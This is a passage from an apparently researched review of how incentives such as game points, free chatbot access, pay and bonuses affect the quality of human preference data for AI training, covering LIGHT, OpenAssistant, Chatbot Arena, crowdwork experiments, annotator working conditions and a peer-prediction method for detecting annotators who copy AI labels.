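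A witty or surprising line might rank poorly because the model hadn't predicted it, so this scoring could tempt players to be predictable in order to climb the leaderboard. Shuster and colleagues found that conversations with more stars made better training data, but this evidence against the concern is partly circular, because the tested model was similar to the one that awarded the stars and the test conversations all had at least nine stars.

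Two other findings are more reassuring. Removing the conversations with the fewest stars made the trained model slightly worse, so players who ignored the scoring still produced useful data. Players also kept writing very differently from the crowdworkers, whose lines had trained the first models. The study did not test the game without stars, so it can't show how much the stars changed what people wrote.

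Many games also fail to hold people's interest. *A Game Interface to Study Semantic Grounding in Text-Based Models* (Mickus, Constant and Paperno, 2021) describes a free game in which players work out which of two words is missing from a set of sentences. It collected just over 7,000 answers in its first month of wide advertising, but people tended to visit only once. The researchers suspected that some of the puzzles were too hard, and were considering a leaderboard to bring players back. Santy and colleagues say they know of no game that has supplied machine learning with data over a long period.

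### Volunteers who wanted an open chatbot

OpenAssistant, the volunteer project whose points depended partly on other users' rankings, offered people the chance to help build a public alternative to the private datasets behind commercial chatbots. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations*, more than 13,500 volunteers contributed over 161,000 messages in 35 languages, along with about 461,000 quality ratings.

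Volunteers could write opening prompts, reply as the user or the assistant, label messages or rank replies. So many chose to write opening prompts that the organisers had to select prompts by lottery. About 52,000 of the 66,000 conversations in the full dataset consist of a single prompt still waiting in that lottery, and only about 11,000 are complete. Unlike a paid project, which can order the work it needs, a volunteer project depends on what people are willing to do.

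Points were one way to steer the volunteers. Replying as the assistant earned more points than writing a prompt because it could require outside research. Points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and towards a level that showed how experienced a volunteer was. Many volunteers also said they enjoyed replying as the assistant most, so people will sometimes do demanding work without pay.

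As in LIGHT, the points may have changed what people wrote. Volunteers earned more when others ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to write whatever other volunteers liked, including confident or entertaining replies that were wrong. But holding back points until others had judged a reply removed much of the reward for submitting poor replies quickly. The organisers don't report a trial without points, which could show which effect was stronger.

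An open project also attracts trolls. The software automatically removed messages that several users had marked as spam, and human moderators could delete the rest. To help the moderators, the organisers built a "Trollboard", a private leaderboard of the users with the most reports, negative labels and down-votes. In a sample of about 75,000 messages, users and moderators had removed just under 5 percent. An automated detector gave the removed messages an average score of 1.39 percent for sexually explicit content, against 0.18 percent for the others. Moderation clearly caught some of the abuse, but these averages don't measure how much it missed.

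Self-selection is harder to correct. The organisers surveyed volunteers through the project's chat server. Of the 270 who replied, 89.1 percent were men, and the median age was 26. More than 95 percent were glad they had contributed, but people who had lost interest were unlikely to see the survey. A few very active users also supplied much of the data.

The organisers suggest giving volunteers random Wikipedia pages to talk about, so that the data depends less on their own interests. This would broaden the range of topics but not the range of volunteers. A project with a budget can recruit older people, women or speakers of a language missing from the data, and this may be the best argument for paying annotators, even if pay doesn't make them more careful.

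The resulting models are inconclusive evidence of how good volunteers' preferences are. Reinforcement learning from the volunteers' rankings improved some test results and not others, whereas InstructGPT had improved more consistently. The organisers suspect this was because their volunteers ranked replies written by people, while a reward model has to judge replies written by a language model. Paid annotators' rankings of human-written replies would have had the same problem.

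### Votes in return for free access

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects explicit preferences from people who have come to use a chatbot. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote. The site combines the votes into a public leaderboard using the Bradley-Terry model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

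Visitors get free use of leading models and access to some unreleased ones. They may also enjoy guessing which model is which, or having a say in how AI develops. LMArena, as the company was then called, told visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

None of these benefits depends on voting carefully. A visitor gets both answers before voting, and any vote reveals the models' names, so someone curious only about the names can click at random. But visitors who want an answer to their question already have a reason to read the replies, and voting honestly then takes hardly any extra effort. Those who don't care can leave without voting, which a paid annotator can't do without losing money. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every nine conversations, although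 some of the site's modes don't prompt for a vote.

*RSI Arena* (2026) gives some idea of how many people vote without reading. It describes a smaller arena that ran for four days at the COLM 2026 conference and online. The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers, and excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, or 77 percent. In a later round with different models, they kept 91 percent, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. Most of these unpaid voters were apparently attentive, but conference visitors may not be typical.

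In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated the effect of careless voting on Arena's leaderboard. When they replaced 10 percent of the votes in a public dataset with random ones, two of the three models they examined moved five places. One moved up and the other down, so chance probably explains much of the change. Random votes pull all models' win rates towards one half without favouring any of them, and the dataset had only 55,000 votes for 64 models. The effect on the ranking should be smaller with more votes.

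Careless voters would be difficult to remove by looking for people who disagree with the rest, because careful people can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve education. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but they still agreed very little. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which would make careless voting harder but would also ask more of people who came to use a free chatbot.

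### Who votes, and whether they change

Arena's voters are largely anonymous. Arena describes them as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't say how many belong to each group. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), a public release of about 136,000 votes from 2025 contains no demographic information, so the language of the prompt is the only clue to who cast them. Researchers therefore can't correct for, say, a shortage of older voters, as they could with a survey.

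Some people also vote far more than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the most active 1 percent of voters cast 22 percent of them. Heavy voters matter less on some sites. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, where the median voter cast 8 votes and only 3.7 percent cast more than 50.

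Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether voters' standards change by looking only at votes on models that had stayed the same. Over the whole period, 17.1 percent of these votes were "both are bad", and for any given pair of models, that share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared when they compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, and differences in the questions didn't explain it. The most likely reason is that people had got used to better AI.

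Voters' choices between two answers were steadier. The stronger model's share of these votes fell in 2023, when there were few votes, but stayed at about two-thirds throughout 2024. If voters had become more careless during 2024, that share should have moved towards one half. A developer can therefore combine comparisons from different months with some confidence, but a "both are bad" vote from 2023 means something different from one cast a year later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could remove most of the drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models changed over the same period.

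Unpaid voters may also be swayed by presentation as easily as paid annotators. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes from the French government-backed site Compar:IA, points out that rankings based on such votes measure what people prefer and don't directly measure accuracy. Arena can adjust its scores for length and formatting, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds a deeper problem in its votes, which don't fit the Bradley-Terry assumption that one score per model is enough to predict every comparison. Differences between groups of voters could be one cause, but the votes alone aren't enough to separate this from the effect of comparing two similar models.

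### Votes that promote a model

Developers benefit when their models rank high on the leaderboard, so some people have a reason to vote for their own model whatever it writes. These votes do more damage than random ones because they consistently favor the same model. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a dataset in which 10 percent of votes promoted one model, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places.

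Much smaller numbers of dishonest votes may be enough. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations on about 1.7 million past votes that adding hundreds could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* put the number at roughly a thousand. Hiding the models' names gives some protection, but both studies found that a determined voter could often tell which model had written an answer.

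The second study's researchers worked with Arena's developers on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and a way to spot suspicious users, and the researchers estimate that the full set of measures makes manipulation substantially more expensive. The simulations show that manipulation is possible but don't measure how often it happens. A few hundred dishonest votes can shift a leaderboard when models have nearly equal scores, but they would probably have little effect on a reward model trained on millions of other votes.

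Developers can also benefit from the leaderboard without casting any votes. Arena lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, so a company can release the version that voters liked best. This could favor models that are good at winning votes, even if every voter is honest.

### Who profits from unpaid work

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. That September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. By October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Besides collecting preference votes, Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry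 out longer tasks.

Voters receive none of this money. Arena can reply that they get free access to expensive models and that it tells them how it uses their data, including that it shares conversations with developers. Split equally among more than 10 million monthly users, $100 million a year would also come to less than $10 each. But the exchange is less balanced for the heaviest voters, who supply far more data than most.

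OpenAssistant answered the same objection more simply, by telling volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset and then releasing the data and the models for anyone to use. LIGHT's players agreed before they started that their conversations could be released.

Fairness also affects whether people keep contributing. Santy and colleagues describe how users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, altered or deleted their own posts after learning that others were profiting from the posts as AI training data. The researchers would like contributors to have a stake in the value of their data, but warn that people who expect payment may start working for the money. On Arena, a fee for each vote would also give people a reason to cast as many votes as possible without reading the answers.

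## Does pay change the quality of the work?

In experiments on crowdwork sites, higher pay and bonuses tend to leave the quality of work unchanged or improve it a little, depending on the task. Santy and colleagues argue that pay weakens people's interest in a task. If so, raising it could make annotators' work worse, but work mostly didn't get worse in these experiments. However, nearly all of them used tasks with right answers, such as finding spelling mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about people who choose the better of two replies.

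### Higher pay without conditions

The best-known negative result comes from two experiments on Mechanical Turk by Mason and Watts (2009). Workers who earned more per task did more tasks but did them no better. They also put a higher value on their work, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to do better work. The method of payment did affect quality, and a quota produced better work for less pay than an equivalent rate for each item.

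Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay could improve quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers got only the base pay of 50 cents, some got an extra dollar however many mistakes they found, and some got the extra dollar only if they found 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found. Under the site's usual terms, both kinds of bonus led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the guaranteed one.

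Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar made workers more careful because they feared that the buyer would reject poor work, which on Mechanical Turk means losing the pay and damaging one's approval rating. To test this, the researchers promised half of the workers that finding a single mistake would be enough to get paid. Workers given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when there was an unconditional dollar.

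Ho and colleagues therefore add workers' beliefs to the usual economic model. In their version, a worker chooses the quality of work that maximises

base pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of earning it − cost of effort

where both chances are the worker's own guesses. Suppose a worker thinks that reading the article again would raise the chance of acceptance from 90 to 95 percent. With 50 cents at stake, the second reading is worth 2.5 cents, and with $1.50 at stake it is worth 7.5 cents. If payment is certain, it is worth nothing.

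This could also explain why Mason and Watts got a different result. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in the earlier experiments may have shaped workers' beliefs about what would be acceptable, so higher pay gave them less reason to do more. An hourly wage for annotators could have the same unstated condition if they expect to lose access to work when a reviewer dislikes their labels.

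### When a bonus helps

Ho and colleagues then varied the size of the bonus and the standard for earning it. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Across the amounts they tried, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar, although the gains levelled off. Workers also found more mistakes when the bonus required 25 or 75 percent of what others had found, but the gain was no longer clear at 100 percent, perhaps because some people gave up.

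Very small bonuses may even make the work worse. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. A sufficiently large bonus for correct answers improved their scores, but a very small one led to lower scores than no bonus.

The task affected the quality of the work as much as the money did. Ho and colleagues tested a $1 bonus on four tasks and also checked whether people without a bonus did better when they spent more time.

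| Task | Workers | Effect of the bonus | Link between time and quality, without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 1.3 more mistakes found | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme tested | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | No significant link |
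| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No significant effect | No significant link |

Without a bonus, workers transcribed 95.2 percent of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75.4 percent of the speech correctly, but people who couldn't understand an accent presumably gained little by listening again. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only when extra effort can improve the result. They advise buyers to run a small trial at fixed pay and see whether workers who take longer do better.

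Four tasks is a small sample, and the link with time is only a correlation, since people who proofread slowly may also be better at spelling. But the conclusion agrees with an earlier review of 74 papers by Camerer and Hogarth, who found that performance pay in laboratory experiments helped mainly on tasks where more effort improves performance.

A pay rule can also change what people think about as they work. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Horton, Chen and Shaw, 2011) compared fourteen schemes on Mechanical Turk. According to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two most effective were the Bayesian truth serum, Prelec's method of asking people to predict other people's answers, and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Under each scheme, workers averaged almost half a correct answer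 more than the control group's 2.08.

The bonuses in that study were only 3 cents on base pay of 30 cents, so thinking about other people's answers may have helped more than the money. The study compared many schemes, so luck could also explain some of the advantage of the best ones. Even if the effect is real, it would have drawbacks as well as benefits when the buyer wants annotators' own preferences.

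### Knowing what good work is

Effort also helps less when annotators don't know what the buyer wants. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested clear instructions and a bonus in the same experiment. On Prolific, 307 people looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and judged whether each entrance was barrier-free for wheelchair users. Some people got precise rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail. Others got an incomplete version of the rules, or only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Within each group, some people could also earn £3 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

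People with the precise rules were right 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for those with the incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for those with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference. People who could earn it were right 80.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for those who could not.

The bonus gave people a strong reason to try. Raising their accuracy from 75 to 85 percent would increase their chance of earning it from 53 to 82 percent, which is worth about 88 pence on average. People offered the bonus seem to have tried harder, since they spent 27 percent longer on each photograph. But the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only among people with the precise rules, who reached about 87 percent. The others may have looked more carefully without knowing what to look for. A modest benefit for them could also have gone undetected,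 because each combination of instructions and pay had only about 50 people.

Laux and colleagues describe the £4.50 base pay in one place as an hourly rate and in another as payment for the whole task, which took less than five minutes. The £3 bonus was therefore either more than eight times the base pay or two-thirds of it, so it is hard to say how large a bonus would be needed elsewhere.

The rules probably look more effective than they are, because one of the researchers used them to write the answer key. Someone given only the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, but the key would mark that answer wrong. So part of the 10.7-point gap reflects who knew the researchers' definition. Similarly, if a developer gave annotators detailed guidelines on what makes a good reply, their labels would agree more closely with the developer's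 view. That is useful for enforcing a safety policy, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn what people like.

Laux and Ho seem to disagree about whether clarity is good, but their workers were unsure about different things. In another of Ho's proofreading experiments, some workers had to find 5 mistakes to earn the bonus, while others had to find 25 percent of the mistakes other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two requirements were nearly the same, but workers given the vaguer one found 1.9 more mistakes. They knew what a spelling mistake was and were unsure only how many they had to find. Laux and colleagues' annotators were unsure what counted as a correct answer, and working harder doesn't resolve that.

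### Praise and the wording of a bonus

*Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing* (Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke, 2026) tested two cheaper ways to motivate people. The experiment had over 5,500 participants and was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their design beforehand. It is closer to preference annotation than the other experiments because part of the task had no right answer.

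Adena and Harke's *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers* (2021) is the plan for an experiment in which participants on Prolific read a newspaper article about a natural disaster, rate the emotions it arouses and mark passages containing particular kinds of information. After each page of questions, some see praise such as "Great work!" for 1.7 seconds, others see thanks such as "Your work matters!" and the rest see a blank screen.

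The researchers also varied how they described a bonus of up to 75 pence for passing three attention checks. For a short article, one group read that they would earn at least 90 pence and gain 25 pence for every check they passed. The other group read that they would earn up to £1.65 and lose 25 pence for every check they failed. Both groups would earn the same amount for the same results, but people often work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

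Praise made people somewhat more satisfied with the job, and describing the bonus as something they could lose worked slightly better than describing it as a gain. But neither treatment had much effect on performance or motivation overall, and the study had so many participants that it would very likely have detected a large effect.

Recognition may still be useful. The praise in this experiment was automatic and didn't depend on how well people had rated the article, so they learned nothing about their work from it. A volunteer who sees other people rank their reply highly, as on OpenAssistant, gets a much more meaningful compliment. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus helped, because everyone could earn it. The attention checks, one of which was to move a slider until the text turned green, were so easy that they could detect only people who had stopped reading.

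Adena and Harke predicted that people who could lose money would "work to rule", taking more care over the parts a buyer could check than over the rest. Such a shift would matter for preference labels, but it was probably small, since the wording had little overall effect on performance.

### Bonuses for thinking alongside an AI

As Yin and colleagues showed, people paid for accuracy may accept an AI's suggestion to save effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when this pays even for people who could do better themselves. Let γ be the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of working the answer out. Accepting is then the better choice whenever

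AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ/(γ + β)

If a correct answer earns people 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and saving the effort of working it out is worth a penny to them, they gain by accepting suggestions from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

To counter this, Holstein and colleagues tried paying extra for independent answers. They split 180 people on Prolific into three groups of 60 and gave each person five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the picture themselves.

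| Payment | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses clearly made people rely less on the AI, but it is doubtful that they changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report that both differences in accuracy are highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. By an ordinary calculation, differences that small between groups of 60 could easily arise by chance.

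The targeted bonus looks more promising on pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, where it was associated with a rise in accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. This result is also less certain than its reported significance implies. With the bonus, participants finished fewer pictures and reported a heavier mental load, which partly offsets any benefit.

Some people with the flat bonus chose to solve a picture and then gave the AI's answer, and a few said they did it for the money. This would be hard to prove with preference labels, because an annotator who picks the same reply as an AI may simply prefer that reply. It would also be harder to know where to offer the bonus. The researchers in this experiment could check whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but preference labels have no correct answers to check against.

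### Paying for the length of a conversation

Conversations also raise the problem of what to pay for. In *CRWIZ*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and colleagues (2020) paired Mechanical Turk workers to deal with a simulated emergency on an offshore energy platform. One worker played the operator. The other played Fred, an automated assistant, controlling the robots and mostly choosing from ready-made messages. Each pair had six minutes to find the problem, fix it and assess the damage.

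In early trials, each worker received a flat $1.40. The researchers then switched to a base payment of 50 cents, plus 15 cents per minute of play and a 20-cent bonus for resolving the emergency. They call this the most successful and cost-effective way to encourage engagement and conversation. But they give no figures for the conversations under flat pay, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the per-minute pay or the bonus.

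The payment by the minute was probably a stronger incentive than the bonus. Only 14 of the 145 conversations earned the bonus, so it was worth about 2 cents on average, while a worker who stayed for all six minutes earned 90 cents. Paying by the minute gives workers a good reason not to abandon a partner, and it limits what the researchers lose when somebody leaves after a minute.

The pay also gave people a reason to stall, because a pair who made no progress earned almost as much as a pair who succeeded. Fred could always send ready-made messages such as "Hold on, 2 seconds". Status updates made up 52 percent of Fred's messages and actions, compared with 43 percent in an earlier laboratory version. The difference may not be due to stalling, because the robots moved more slowly online, which left Fred more time to fill. The researchers also removed conversations in which people clearly weren't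 taking part, so we can't tell from the remaining ones how common that was.

How pay depends on time also matters. The published totals suggest that successful pairs received the full 90 cents even if they finished early. Otherwise, a pair who finished more than 80 seconds early would have lost more in per-minute pay than they gained from the bonus. The fastest pair finished 107 seconds early, so they would have earned more by failing.

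Paying by conversation length would create similar problems if annotators chatted with a model and compared its replies. They might ask questions they didn't care about, or continue after an answer that would have satisfied a real user. A flat fee instead encourages the shortest conversation the rules allow. A possible compromise is to pay for time up to a limit and let annotators end the conversation early without losing money, though *CRWIZ* doesn't test this.

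### What carries over to preference labels

None of these studies measured how pay affects preference labels. The golden-question trial by Liu, Cai and colleagues used preference labels but offered everyone the same bonus. The other experiments give some idea of when a bonus might work. The clearest gains came when extra effort could improve the result, workers knew what counted as good work, and the bonus was large enough to notice.

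Paying annotators to read more carefully could improve their labels on some comparisons. If one of two explanations of inflation contains a subtle mistake, an annotator who reads both closely is more likely to find it. If both explanations are correct and differ only in tone, another five minutes of reading may not change the annotator's preference, and a bonus for the extra time would then not improve the label.

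Any improvement would also be hard to detect. If a bonus raised annotators' commitment level from 0.80 to 0.95, the share choosing the more popular reply would rise only from 68.4 to 71.9 percent on pairs where careful annotators split 73 to 27. Detecting that change reliably would take about 3,800 labels in each group, compared with about 220 for questions with a clearly correct answer. It would take more if each annotator supplied many of the labels. A small study could easily find no effect even if the bonus had made annotators much more careful.

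The effect of pay could also depend on how interesting the task is. Laux and colleagues cite several reviews that all find financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work but reach different conclusions about interesting work. Annotation can be uninteresting, such as sorting hundreds of near-identical replies, or interesting, such as arguing with a model about one's own field.

### Pay and conditions in the industry

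Advertised pay for annotators varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. Annotators may earn less per hour than the advertised rate if they have to wait for tasks.

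Waiting for tasks is common, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity. The 160 US data workers surveyed reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. Twenty-six percent spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.80 for each hour at the computer. A union survey may attract people with complaints, so these figures may not describe the whole workforce.

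The survey also identified conditions that could directly affect quality. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they hadn't had enough training for. The report lists unclear evaluation metrics, unpaid training and loss of access to work among workers' other problems. A tight time limit stops people from making the extra effort that a bonus might encourage, and poor training leaves them unsure what good work is.

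In its guide *Incentive Structures*, Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, recommends paying by the hour rather than by the task, at least at first. It warns that people paid by the task will rush and pick the easiest tasks. Hourly pay removes most of that pressure but gives people less reason to work efficiently, so Mercor suggests monitoring how long they take, limiting the paid time per task or adding bonuses. It acknowledges that a time limit discourages people from taking on complex tasks. The guide doesn't report any test of these recommendations.

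Hourly workers' rates can still fall. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which paid $21 an hour, and soon offered its workers places on another project, Nova, at $16. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Musen was a project for Meta that had about 5,000 workers at its peak, and one contractor had understood that it would last until the end of the year. Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and more hours.

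A worker using the name Katya gave a similar account to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). She lost content-marketing work to AI, then joined a Mercor project writing model prompts, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. She had to install monitoring software and didn't learn who the client was, but she enjoyed the work and the pay was good. The project stopped two days after she started and was later cancelled. Mercor then offered her a job assessing chatbot conversations, with an introductory call 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening. She was afraid of losing this job too, so she worked until she had to sleep.

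Reports from other platforms are less complete. The annotators' newsletter Breaking Even This Week repeats claims that effective pay on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for gig workers, fell from about $50 to $20 an hour, and that some people did 40 hours of unpaid onboarding. Another issue describes empty task queues as the main complaint at Telus. It also mentions a contented worker at Babel Audio who earned $4.38 for each 15-minute conversation, or about $17.50 an hour, not counting any time spent waiting.

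These conditions could affect preference labels. Tired people may read less, and people who expect a project to disappear may rush to finish as many tasks as they can. Fear of losing access could also make people more careful, as the risk of rejection seems to have done for the proofreaders. None of the experiments varied unpaid training, waiting time or job security, and none compared hourly with per-task pay for preference labels. Anthropic's early project used both kinds of pay, but on different sites with different workers, so its results don't separate the effect of pay from differences between the workers.

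## Do annotators game the rules?

Annotators do game the rules, but the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of gaming than for others. Many people save effort, for instance by having a chatbot do the task. Some produce whatever the buyer measures, even when the buyer needs something else. In theory, annotators could also misreport their preferences to change how the finished model behaves. Because people who save effort usually don't care what the model learns, a defence against them may do nothing about people who lie to steer it, and vice versa.

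### Guessing and spotting the checks

The simplest ways for annotators to save effort are to guess or to give whichever label is most common in the data. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats both as common habits observed in earlier studies. Golden questions should expose most annotators who do this, unless they learn to recognise the questions.

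Suppose an annotator spots a share s of the golden questions and takes full care on those, but works at their usual commitment level η on everything else. The golden questions will then show a commitment level of

s + (1 − s)η

If an annotator's true η is 0.5 and they spot half of the golden questions, they get 87.5 percent of all golden questions right instead of 75 percent. Their η then appears to be 0.75, though their ordinary labels are no better.

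### How many annotators use AI

The best-known estimates of AI use are for writing tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate how many had used a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, report that estimate as 30 to 40 percent. They also cite a 2025 study by Simone Zhang and colleagues in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

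These figures are close, but they measure different things. The 2023 estimate depends on how well researchers can recognise AI use, while the Prolific figure leaves out anyone who used AI and didn't admit it. The earlier estimate may also be too low now that chatbots are much better and more popular.

Neither figure is a rate for preference labels. Annotators who only click save no typing by asking a chatbot, so they may be less tempted to use one. But they still save the effort of reading, and a click has no writing style that could reveal the chatbot's use.

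Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdwork, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. This is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, not the share of workers who caused it. It could be too high as an estimate for the whole field, because researchers worried about AI use were more likely to respond, or too low, because some may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had noticed it. (Nine of the 155 also admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

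Most of the researchers' evidence was circumstantial. Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, and only five had used detection software, which is unreliable. Even so, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, so some honest workers may have lost money because researchers mistook their fluent writing for AI output.

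Thirty-one of the 44 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Ten had disabled copy and paste. These precautions didn't stop everyone. The survey can't measure how many people they stopped, because a researcher whose precautions worked perfectly would not be among the 44.

The survey also doesn't show how pay affects AI use. Two respondents thought people use AI less when the pay is fair and they have enough time for a meaningful task. That seems plausible, since per-task pay rewards speed and a chatbot is fast, but nobody in the survey had tested it.

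### Detecting copied labels

To catch annotators who copy their labels from an AI, Zhang and colleagues measure how much two annotators agree beyond what the AI's labels can explain. Simply looking for labels that match the AI's would work poorly, because honest annotators often agree with the AI too. Paying for agreement would reward copying.

The buyer first has a language model label the questions. To score an annotator, the buyer picks a question and a peer who also answered it, and calculates

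(1 if their answers match) − (1 if the annotator's answer matches the peer's answer to a different question that the AI labelled the same way)

The annotator's score is the average over many such draws. This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer-prediction rule, except that the AI must have given both questions the same label. For answers on a scale, the method also learns from the data which pairs of answers count as agreement.

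To see why the change helps, suppose an AI prefers the first reply in half of all pairs and the second reply in the rest. Within each group, careful people choose the AI's favourite 90 percent of the time on half of the pairs and 30 percent of the time on the other half. The table shows the average scores, assuming that anyone who copies gets the same labels as the buyer's AI.

| Annotator and peer | Original rule | Rule with matching AI labels |
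|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| One careful, one copying | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both copying | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the original rule, two people who copy score more than twice as much as two careful people. Under the new rule, copying earns nothing, because someone who copies gives the same answer to every question in the group. Careful people still score well because they agree on which of the AI's choices are wrong.

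In practice, the buyer's AI labels won't exactly match the ones an annotator copied from an AI. Zhang and colleagues asked five language models to label each question three times and found that two sets of labels from the same model agreed more than the third set could explain. This leftover agreement was often larger when the buyer and the annotator used different models. But when both used the same model, careful people's labels generally agreed with each other more strongly than the AI's labels agreed with theirs or with each other.

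That is enough for the method to work against people who take care on some questions and copy or guess on the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works against people who read both replies and then blend their own opinion with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical for someone trying to save effort. But an annotator could easily do it without meaning to cheat, by asking a chatbot for a second opinion and finding it persuasive.

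The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. Each type made up as much as 20 percent of the crowd. The researchers calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

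| Method | Average AUC | AUC in a bad case (bottom 10 percent of trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Original peer-prediction rule | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement where both differ from the AI | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Estimating each annotator's error rate | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Rule with matching AI labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The new method's advantage is large here, but it was much smaller on three tasks that involved labelling hateful, offensive or toxic comments. On those tasks, the original rule already scored between 0.84 and 0.92, and the new method scored between 0.85 and 0.94. AI labels for half the questions were usually enough for the new method to beat the original rule.

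An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify withholding pay. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators are cheating and a buyer sets the threshold to catch 16 of them. If the scores of cheaters and honest annotators follow bell curves of the same width, the buyer will also flag about 21 honest annotators. Buyers would do better to use the score to decide whose work to check more closely, or to estimate how much of a dataset is suspect.

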